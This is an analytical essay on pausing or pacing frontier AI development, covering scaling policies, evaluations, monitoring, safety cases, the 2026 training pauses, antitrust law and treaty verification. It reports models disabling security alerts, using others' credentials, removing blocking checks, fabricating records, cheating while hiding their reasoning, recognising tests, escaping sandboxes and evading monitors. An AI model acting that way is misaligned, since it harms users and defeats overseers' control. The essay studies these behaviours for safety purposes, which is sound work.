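A wait therefore slows a company most when a new model would speed it up most, which is good. But 14 days is very short. Losing a week per generation would barely slow a company that releases a new frontier model every few months.

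A waiting period also needs someone to check it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the critic's blog techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic exempts work on alignment and security and decides for itself what counts. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could be classed as exempt or not.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the user, the model, the type of work and the chip-hours, and publish the share that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, slowing down means cutting that share from 66% to 20%. They admit that a company under pressure could cheat the basic version, but think stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. The same logs could also be used to check whether a company had kept to its waiting period.

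In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work counts as capabilities research. They would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but then the company would have no reason to move its chips to safety research. Their definition also leaves out work that uses little compute. This makes the rule easier to apply, but a good idea for a new training method might take very few chips to find.

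### Who has to prove what

Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer keeps scaling until a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The 2023 open letter instead called for a halt while experts wrote rules to make advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

With a good test, this difference may not matter. Take the run from the earlier worked example, with a 4% chance of catastrophe and a test that wrongly fails 10% of safe runs:

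| | Test catches 75% of dangerous runs | Test catches 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the run passes | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| Risk if the run fails | 24% | 9% |

Suppose a permissive company stops only if the risk is above 10%, and a strict one continues only if it is below 1.5%. With the better test, both continue after a pass and stop after a fail. With the weaker one, the permissive company continues and the strict one stops whatever the result, so the burden of proof alone determines what each does. Much of the argument between supporters of scaling policies and supporters of a pause is really about how good the tests are.

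Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He thought that anyone asking a company to stop should also say what would let it resume, which most calls for a pause did not. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company pauses if it sees a stated danger sign and resumes once stated safeguards are in place. Under the six-month pause in the letter, companies would have stopped on a given date whatever their tests showed, and could have resumed six months later even if nobody had learned anything.

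A conditional pause is better matched to the danger than an unconditional one, but it is harder to enforce because people can argue about whether the conditions apply. It also works only if the tests detect the danger sign and the company then keeps its promise. Simeon Campos, who works on AI risk management, objected in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the policies never said how much risk was acceptable. Without a stated limit, a company could call almost any safeguard sufficient.

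### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models were about to become too capable for its safeguards.

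Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to catch gains from later training. It aimed to set warning signs that would appear at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the warning signs at one test would therefore be at no more than four-sixths of the dangerous level by the next. Its effective compute could then grow by at least a factor of 1.5 before the model became dangerous, provided that ability grew smoothly with effective compute and the tests could detect the warning signs.

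In May 2025 Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule this out. This moved part of the burden of proof, since uncertainty alone was now enough to require stronger safeguards, though it did not stop Anthropic from releasing the model.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, weakened the promise to stop. Anthropic replaced much of the old structure with safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Nathan Calvin includes this change in a list of complaints reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. He also objects that a separate, weaker framework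 Anthropic wrote alongside the policy has no binding rules on using models inside the company. Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during internal use, before or outside any public release.

The new policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. An earlier version defined this roughly as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in one year. Within months of the new policy, after METR's review, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the current threshold. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands. METR's factor of two seems to match the older definition, but METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025, which may differ from the 2018 to 2024 average. Unless a policy defines its baseline precisely, a company and its critics can both claim to be right about whether the company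 has crossed the threshold.

Amodei says that Anthropic would still stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi replies that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find that out. The 2023 policy, at least on paper, required a pause if tests gave particular results. If the company promises only to stop when it loses confidence, the decision is left to people who have strong reasons to remain confident. Supporters of the change can answer that no company would keep the stricter promise while its rivals went ahead.

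### Testing what models can do and how they behave

Tests of dangerous abilities are the most developed source of evidence for lifting a stop on training. They are more convincing when a model succeeds than when it fails. Breaking into a practice network shows that a model has that ability. If it fails, the testers may have used the wrong instructions or given it too little time, or it might succeed after a few more weeks of reinforcement learning. Anthropic set a safety margin in 2023 partly to allow for these possibilities.

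Alignment tests measure what a model will do, which is harder to establish. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that check, for example, whether an agent attacks systems outside its assignment or hides a problem from its user. The company also monitors models as they work, and it found a case that testers would probably not have written in advance. A user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, and the agent turned off security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them too.

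Some failures are too rare to find by waiting for them, so OpenAI gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations where a model misbehaves. These agents change the task, check the model's response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

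Such searches are necessary partly because clean results from ordinary tests prove very little about rare events. If a model does nothing wrong in n independent trials, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is about 3/n:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. A company that then gave the model a million tasks a day might see 1,000 failures daily. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million, the company would need three million trials without a failure, and those trials would have to closely resemble real work. Auditor agents do better by looking where failures are likely, but nobody can turn an unsuccessful search into a failure rate, because nobody knows how well the auditor searched.

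Evidence about one model may also not carry over to the next. OpenAI says that what gave it confidence in one generation may not be enough for another. This is a serious limitation when deciding whether to train a new model, because the developer can test only the current generation.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave differently in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of its automated alignment audits.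 A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of audits it recognised may have been higher.

Those models are now old, and the problem has probably got worse. OpenAI says that newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results, artificial data and obstacles that look deliberately placed, so a test that seemed realistic to older models may be obviously artificial to newer ones. OpenAI has tried replaying real conversations with simulated tools, but small errors in the simulation can still reveal that it is a test.

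Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied "metagaming", in which a model considers what an evaluator wants, and found that models that often did this respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests, so their scores made them look worse than they were. The tests were still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in them also tended to do better in real use.

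This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary carelessness, but much less so about a model that behaves well on a test in order to misbehave later. The weaker test in the table above illustrates the effect of such a model. If the test missed two-thirds of the dangerous runs that the better test catches, a pass would lower the risk only from 4% to 3.4%, but a fail would still raise it to 9%. Developers should therefore continue to take bad results seriously even when good ones have lost most of their value.

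### Reading a model's reasoning

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads the steps that a reasoning model writes out and looks for signs of trouble. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. A monitor that saw the reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions. But when the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

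Models also leave things out without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both results can be true because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, whereas cheating on a long programming task usually takes some planning, which appears in the text.

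Both companies expect this method to weaken. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman says it may work less well as models show less of their computation. Kaplan agrees that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally. IT之家 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning when asked to. A model that can do this on request might also do it without being asked, though nobody has shown that Mythos 5.1 does.

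That is why OpenAI wants the proof for crossing its first limit to be about monitoring. Pachocki's one example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Such a milestone would need a number to be useful. For instance, testers could plant known misbehaviour in thousands of tasks and require a monitor to catch 99% of it without seeing the reasoning, then repeat the test on the next generation to see whether the rate held up. Neither company has proposed a figure.

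Despite this record, Kaplan thinks monitoring models can still catch specific offences, such as escaping from a test environment or tampering with a score, if developers strengthen the monitors as they scale up the models being watched. That seems plausible for actions that leave traces on a computer, but it is doubtful for subtly bad advice, which may leave none.

### Safety cases

No single test is enough, so developers need a way to combine their evidence. Builders of nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft have long used safety cases for this. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this run will not let a model take control of our systems". It breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. It plans to use its auditor agents as a main source of evidence.

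Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. Inability was enough for GPT-4, but it is a poor argument for a much larger run because the results are so hard to forecast. The argument for trustworthiness depends on alignment tests that models are learning to recognise. Relying on AI advisers raises the same problem, because the advisers' trustworthiness would also have to be tested.

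That leaves control, at least for the training itself. The developer would have to show that the model can't reach the internet or other agents during training, that thieves can't copy its files, and that someone will notice misbehaviour quickly and stop the run. OpenAI already tracks warning signs during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A reviewer can test these claims directly. OpenAI believed the agents in its July test were isolated from one another, but a reviewer who had tried to pass a message between two of them might have found that they weren't.

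Since the finished model's capabilities are unknown, a sensible safety case would cover only part of the training run. A developer might get approval to train to a certain loss, test a saved copy of the model, and then write a new safety case for the next stage. This takes longer, but the developer doesn't have to prove something about a model that doesn't exist yet.

Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case, but in 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. AI companies have a similar temptation to assume the next model is safe, because no earlier model has been catastrophic.

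Outside review is the usual remedy, but reviewers need both access and power. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators now working inside the companies have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised. He doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on a bad result. He still favors auditing every company's risk reports, though he expects a company determined to game the process could do so.

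### How each observation should count

An observation is strong evidence if it is much more likely with a dangerous model than with a safe one, or the reverse. The weights below are judgments based on the evidence above.

| Observation before or during a run | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The run would use ten times the compute of any model the developer has tested | Towards smaller steps | Moderate: certain in advance, but a loose guide to ability |
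| The forecast loss is well below that of any tested model | Towards stopping partway to test | Moderate to strong: new abilities have appeared this way |
| The forecast loss is above an agreed limit | Towards continuing | Weak: reinforcement learning can add ability anyway |
| The current model shows a dangerous ability that existing safeguards can't contain | Towards stopping | Strong: a success can't be a failure of the test |
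| The current model fails hard tests of dangerous abilities after serious attempts to make it succeed | Towards continuing | Moderate for a small step, weak for a large one |
| An agent gets out of its test or training environment | Towards stopping | Very strong until the developer knows how it happened and has fixed it |
| Alignment tests find nothing, and the model often recognises tests | Towards continuing | Weak |
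| Monitors catch nearly all planted misbehaviour in two successive generations | Towards continuing | Moderate to strong: it is direct evidence that a method carries over |
| The model can keep its plans out of its written reasoning | Towards stopping | Moderate, or strong if no other monitor works |
| Outside reviewers find that AI has doubled the pace of AI research | Towards longer waits between models | Moderate: the range of estimates is wide |
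| A safety case survives attack by reviewers who have full access | Towards continuing | Strong, but only for the stage it covers |
| Only the developer has reviewed the safety case | Towards continuing | Weak |

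## What a pause achieves when rivals can continue

How much a pause achieves depends heavily on who joins it. If a developer stops for good reasons but its competitors carry on, the pause may delay the next advance by only a few months, and a less careful company may make it first.

| Who stops | What they gain | What they lose | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Time to fix its own safeguards, and fewer accidents in its own training | Its lead, some revenue, perhaps some staff | Evaluators working inside the company |
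| All leading American companies | A longer delay, with no company falling behind the others | Part of their lead over China, and some competition | Shared auditors or a government agency |
| All states | A delay that lasts as long as the agreement does | The benefits of better models, for everyone | Inspectors with access to data centres and chip records |

### How long the next advance is delayed

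Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for T months, while the rival continues at its old pace. The delay before somebody reaches the next level of ability is then:

delay = the smaller of T and L

A company that pauses while its rivals continue delays the next advance only by the length of its lead, if it has one. For example, a company that is three months ahead and stops for a year delays the advance by three months, then spends the other nine months behind.

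Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei as saying that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. If so, one company could pause for a few months at most before a rival caught up, and all the American companies together could pause for six to twelve months before Chinese companies did. A worldwide pause has no such limit, because no rival would still be training.

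The formula leaves out how companies affect each other. Followers copy the leader's methods and train on its models' answers, so they may slow down when it stops, but they may also speed up because they now have a chance to win. If somebody steals the leader's model, L immediately drops to zero. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models partly to prevent such theft, and Mathur reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

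### One company stops

Anthropic has argued that a pause by one company would do little. In June 2026 its research institute wrote that stopping alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what should happen next. Felstead (2026) quotes this in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and points to the 2023 open letter as a warning. The letter collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

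A company can reasonably fear that a less careful rival will take the lead if it pauses. But every company can give this reason to keep going, since each may believe that it is the most careful, and an outsider can't tell which of them is right. The argument is also weaker against a short pause, because a company that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be in front when it restarts.

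Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by continuing no matter what the others do, but all would be better off if everyone stopped. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, rejects this description. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes his view that the danger is now so great that it is irrational for anyone to work on capabilities at a leading lab, and that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow.

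Which of them is right depends on how dangerous the work is. Take two evenly matched companies. Each earns 10 if both continue, 30 if it continues alone, 8 if both stop, and 0 if it stops alone. Each company that continues also exposes both to an expected loss of x from a possible catastrophe. With these invented numbers:

| Expected loss (x) | What the companies do without an agreement |
|---|---|
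| Below 1 | Both continue, and both prefer that to stopping together |
| 1 to 10 | Both continue, although both would be better off stopping together |
| 10 to 22 | One continues and the other stops |
| Above 22 | Both stop |

The companies face a prisoner's dilemma only if x is between 1 and 10. Irving in effect places them above that range. In August 2026, thezvi didn't agree that they had reached that point, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier. The companies probably estimate x too low from society's point of view, because executives weigh the harm to their company, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

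Stopping alone can also be very expensive. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a LessWrong post, describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and a model that fails its safety checks. The company loses perhaps $2 billion in value a day and faces enormous pressure to find the smallest fix that lets training resume. The figure is a guess, but the pressure is plausible and could turn a pause meant for research into a rush to pass the checks.

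Amodei is more hopeful about setting an example. In his November essay, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that rivals then become much more interested in those practices. An example may be enough to spread practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing a risk report or letting in evaluators. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress just when it could take the lead.

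A company that pauses to repair its safeguards prevents some accidents of its own, even if the industry moves just as fast. Several of the accidents of 2026 happened during a company's own tests and training.

### The pauses of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, nobody had much evidence about what a company would do with a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause was the first time it had halted any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Several more interruptions followed.

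| Company and date | What stopped | Stated reason | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face break-in | Lifted job by job; many Astra jobs were still off on 18 August | Jobs that met the new security rules |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests |
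| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Too little evidence of alignment | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 11 days | Work on less capable models |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | No new date reported | Frontier training, from 1 October |
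| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Better security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January | Sales of current models, and smaller research projects |

The July and August details come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the restart date comes from the company's later post *Path to Astra*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Astra, a cancelled release rather than a training pause. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests and its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks that summer, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

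OpenAI's August pause partly tested its promise, in the Preparedness Framework, to halt development if a model reached the Critical level. On 7 August it decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to customers with the most dangerous abilities blocked. The commitment produced about four weeks of partial restrictions. OpenAI can argue that it promised to stop only until it had strong safeguards, and that it used the time to build them. It moved safety research to the new secure systems first, and its monitoring now uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

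The September pause gives the clearest evidence that stopping can be useful. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between machines and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found and restarted reinforcement learning on 1 October. It says its agents did not find an easy way onto the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors. These fixes improved the containment of the models, but OpenAI has not claimed that it learned during the eleven days why the models try to get out, which is the kind of understanding Labenz wanted from a pause.

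OpenAI's rivals kept working during its eleven-day pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before it ended. In their November essay, Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure. Eleven days is short compared with a lead of a few months, so we can't tell from the 2026 record how a long pause by one company would affect its lead.

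Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. In his view, each company should decide when its own model is ready. That approach works for faults that harm the company's own customers, but it works badly for a danger that falls mostly on other people.

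### What outsiders can check

Only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining, so outsiders cannot confirm that it waited six weeks. The same is true of any delay a company measures against its own private schedule. Restarts are also hard to see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

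Some parts of an announcement are more convincing because they would be hard to fake. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects. If it does, its capabilities work will slow whether or not the November date was real. Former colleagues and recruiters would probably notice if those people never changed jobs.

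Evaluators inside the company could check much more. They could not reconstruct an abandoned schedule either, but they could confirm that the company was keeping a promise about how it uses its chips, such as "no pretraining run above 10^25 FLOP before 15 January". None of the pauses in the table included a figure like that.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture an obvious reason not to upset its client. The evidence against METR is weaker, because it says it takes no money from AI companies and its findings have embarrassed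 both Anthropic and OpenAI. In October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported that agents at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

### All the leading companies slow down

Soon after the Hugging Face break-in, staff at several AI companies and many outside researchers signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments to help develop the technical and legal tools to slow automated AI development later if that became necessary, but not asking anyone to stop. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability get built. One supporter described pacing as preventing a sharp acceleration, whereas a pause would slow current progress.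 Many of the signatories want progress to be faster than it is today.

They fear that AI will soon do all the work of building its successors. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, expects that companies could then improve a model as much each day as they now do in three to six months. People would have no time to test one model before the next arrived. Even if his numbers are far too high, a company would need a way to slow down before that point, and building one takes time.

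On 12 September, Amodei (2026) turned this into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and he worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed that evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman matched the promise on evaluators the same day.

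An agreement on pace is much harder, because each company has to trust the others to keep to it. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check one another. They would also need to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes.

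### The antitrust problem

American law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms under the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause is on its face an agreement among competitors not to develop products.

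A good motive may not protect an agreement to pause from antitrust law. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat the risk of extinction differently from the risk of unsafe engineering, but a company that tests this risks years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

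The legal risk of a pause depends on how companies arrange it. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and others working on similar models pause until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A signed contract with inspections and penalties carries the most risk. Those terms would make a pause hold, but they would also be a plaintiff's best evidence.

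On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies on public statements, especially Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need a legal waiver and Altman's reply, two days later, that OpenAI would not wait for one. An OpenAI executive then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety fears are fake. The weak point in their case is that the companies' public commitments concern outside evaluators, and nobody has announced an agreed rate of progress.

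Opponents of an antitrust waiver have a serious argument that letting the largest companies agree to improve their products more slowly would leave customers paying the same for worse products, and could force smaller rivals to follow rules that the largest companies helped write. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some members of Congress, regulators and smaller technology firms share the worry.

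Companies could slow down together without a general antitrust exemption. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold would remove most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than agreeing among themselves. Hammond prefers section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims. Companies could also register joint safety research under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protects them only in part. All of these protections depend on government involvement, which also answers some of the cartel objection, because officials can insist that a pause cover only the dangerous work and end when the danger has passed.

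### Objections from the 2023 pause debate

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum hosted a debate on whether to pause AI. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of language models at the research group EleutherAI, wrote the best-known case against a pause, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She expected any realistic pause to leave out some countries, so research would move to places with looser rules. She also expected chips and methods to keep improving during the pause, and AI ability to jump suddenly when it ended.

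The jump, or compute overhang, could be large. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI's stock of chips grew about 16-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If the stock kept growing at that rate during a two-year pause, the company could start its next run with 16 times the compute it would have used before the pause, using the same share of its chips for the same length of time. If methods also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would rise nearly 150-fold (16 × 9) in one step. Without a pause, the company might reach the same level, but it would train and test several models along the way.

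The effect is small for the pauses of 2026. At the same rate of growth, six weeks adds about 18% to a company's chips. Longer pauses could also end with a limit on growth like the one Christiano proposed. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them, although they would still want them to serve customers. Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a long pause with no plan for ending it, but a weak objection to short delays.

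Belrose's worry about methods is harder to answer. A pause on large training runs leaves thousands of researchers with spare chips and a strong reason to get more out of small runs. They will probably improve reinforcement learning and get models to reason for longer. Inspectors will find this work harder to notice because it doesn't need a giant pretraining run. Caputo made a similar point about rules based on the scale of pretraining. Organisers of a pause can also limit research, but then they have to monitor ideas as well as data centres.

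Her most distinctive argument was that safety research needs strong models to study. She said researchers had spent years thinking about alignment before large language models existed and had made little progress. In his September essay, Amodei agrees that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. Those models could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so he compares aligning them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that spending an extra year or two on them could greatly reduce the risk.

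If researchers can learn so much from today's models, Belrose's argument that they need better ones is no longer a reason to train a larger model right away. Labenz's proposal also looks premature, at least as a way to learn about deception, although he had already found problems with misuse in his own tests.

In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, wrote that if everyone shared his views, he would want a global pause, backed by law, on making AI more capable. It would cover large training runs, production of the chips most useful for them, and research into better methods. But he was unsure about a partial pause, which might let less cautious developers catch up or lead to faster scaling later, when AI was more dangerous. These views are consistent, because such a global pause would block most of the ways around a pause that Belrose described,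 while a partial pause leaves at least one open.

### How states could detect large training runs

A worldwide pause needs a way to detect violations. A training run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's is hard to hide as long as it requires about half a million H100s and a gigawatt of power. Satellite images can show the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, and utilities know who buys the electricity. Very few factories can make the chips, so governments could also record each chip as it leaves the factory and check later where it is.

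Finding a data center doesn't reveal whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a record of the numbers it was working on. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips, ask the owner to account for the records, and repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the results matched.

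A small sample would be enough if the list of chips was complete. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden run. An inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one of the guilty chips:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This doesn't cover chips that were never listed, which is why factory records matter so much. A country could also split a training run across many small sites, though the run would be somewhat slower.

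### The MIRI treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China, with these ceilings:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
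| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| Clusters with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Kept in declared facilities under monitoring |

The ban would start at about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute, well below today's frontier. People could keep using existing models that the coalition considered safe. Inspectors would track chips from the factory onwards and check how their owners used them.

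The limit of 16 chips follows from the ceiling of 10^24 operations, though it seems extreme. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to reach that ceiling. With a limit of 1,000 chips, a cheat could reach it in about a month. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of 16 could still do small runs, since 10^22 operations would take only 18 days.

MIRI would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. Without this ban, methods improving threefold each year would let a training run at the ceiling match GPT-4 in under three years. The ban is probably the hardest part to enforce, because researchers can develop ideas without a data centre, whose building and electricity use are easier to detect. MIRI proposes legal bans and several kinds of checks, but these would intrude much further into ordinary science than chip inspections do. It also concedes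 that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### The United States and China

The United States and China have barely begun to cooperate on AI. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. Another exchange is due by November. The channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's training, and on 26 September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

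Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. He also wants the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions protect the lead that gives American companies room to slow down, but they may make China less willing to open its data centres to inspectors. Hammond would deal with China only after the American companies have settled their own rules. The AI Futures Project also thinks domestic rules may be a good place to start, although in its scenario, *AI 2040*, the international agreement comes first.

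### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, but that slowing down is necessary. Whether a slowdown is more feasible than a stop depends on how long it lasts. American companies could slow down for up to about six to twelve months without China's agreement and still be level or ahead at the end, if his estimate of their lead is right and nobody steals their models. A longer slowdown would need the same inspections and trust between governments as a pause, so if a verified pause is impossible, a long verified slowdown is too.

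Whether stopping is undesirable is a separate question. Amodei's only arguments against the worldwide pause that Mowshowitz asked him about are the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely. A slowdown also loses some of those benefits, and his September essay is more cautious about safety than the slogan. He writes there that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, the length of the delay matters more than whether anyone calls it a pause, and Anthropic has so far announced six weeks.
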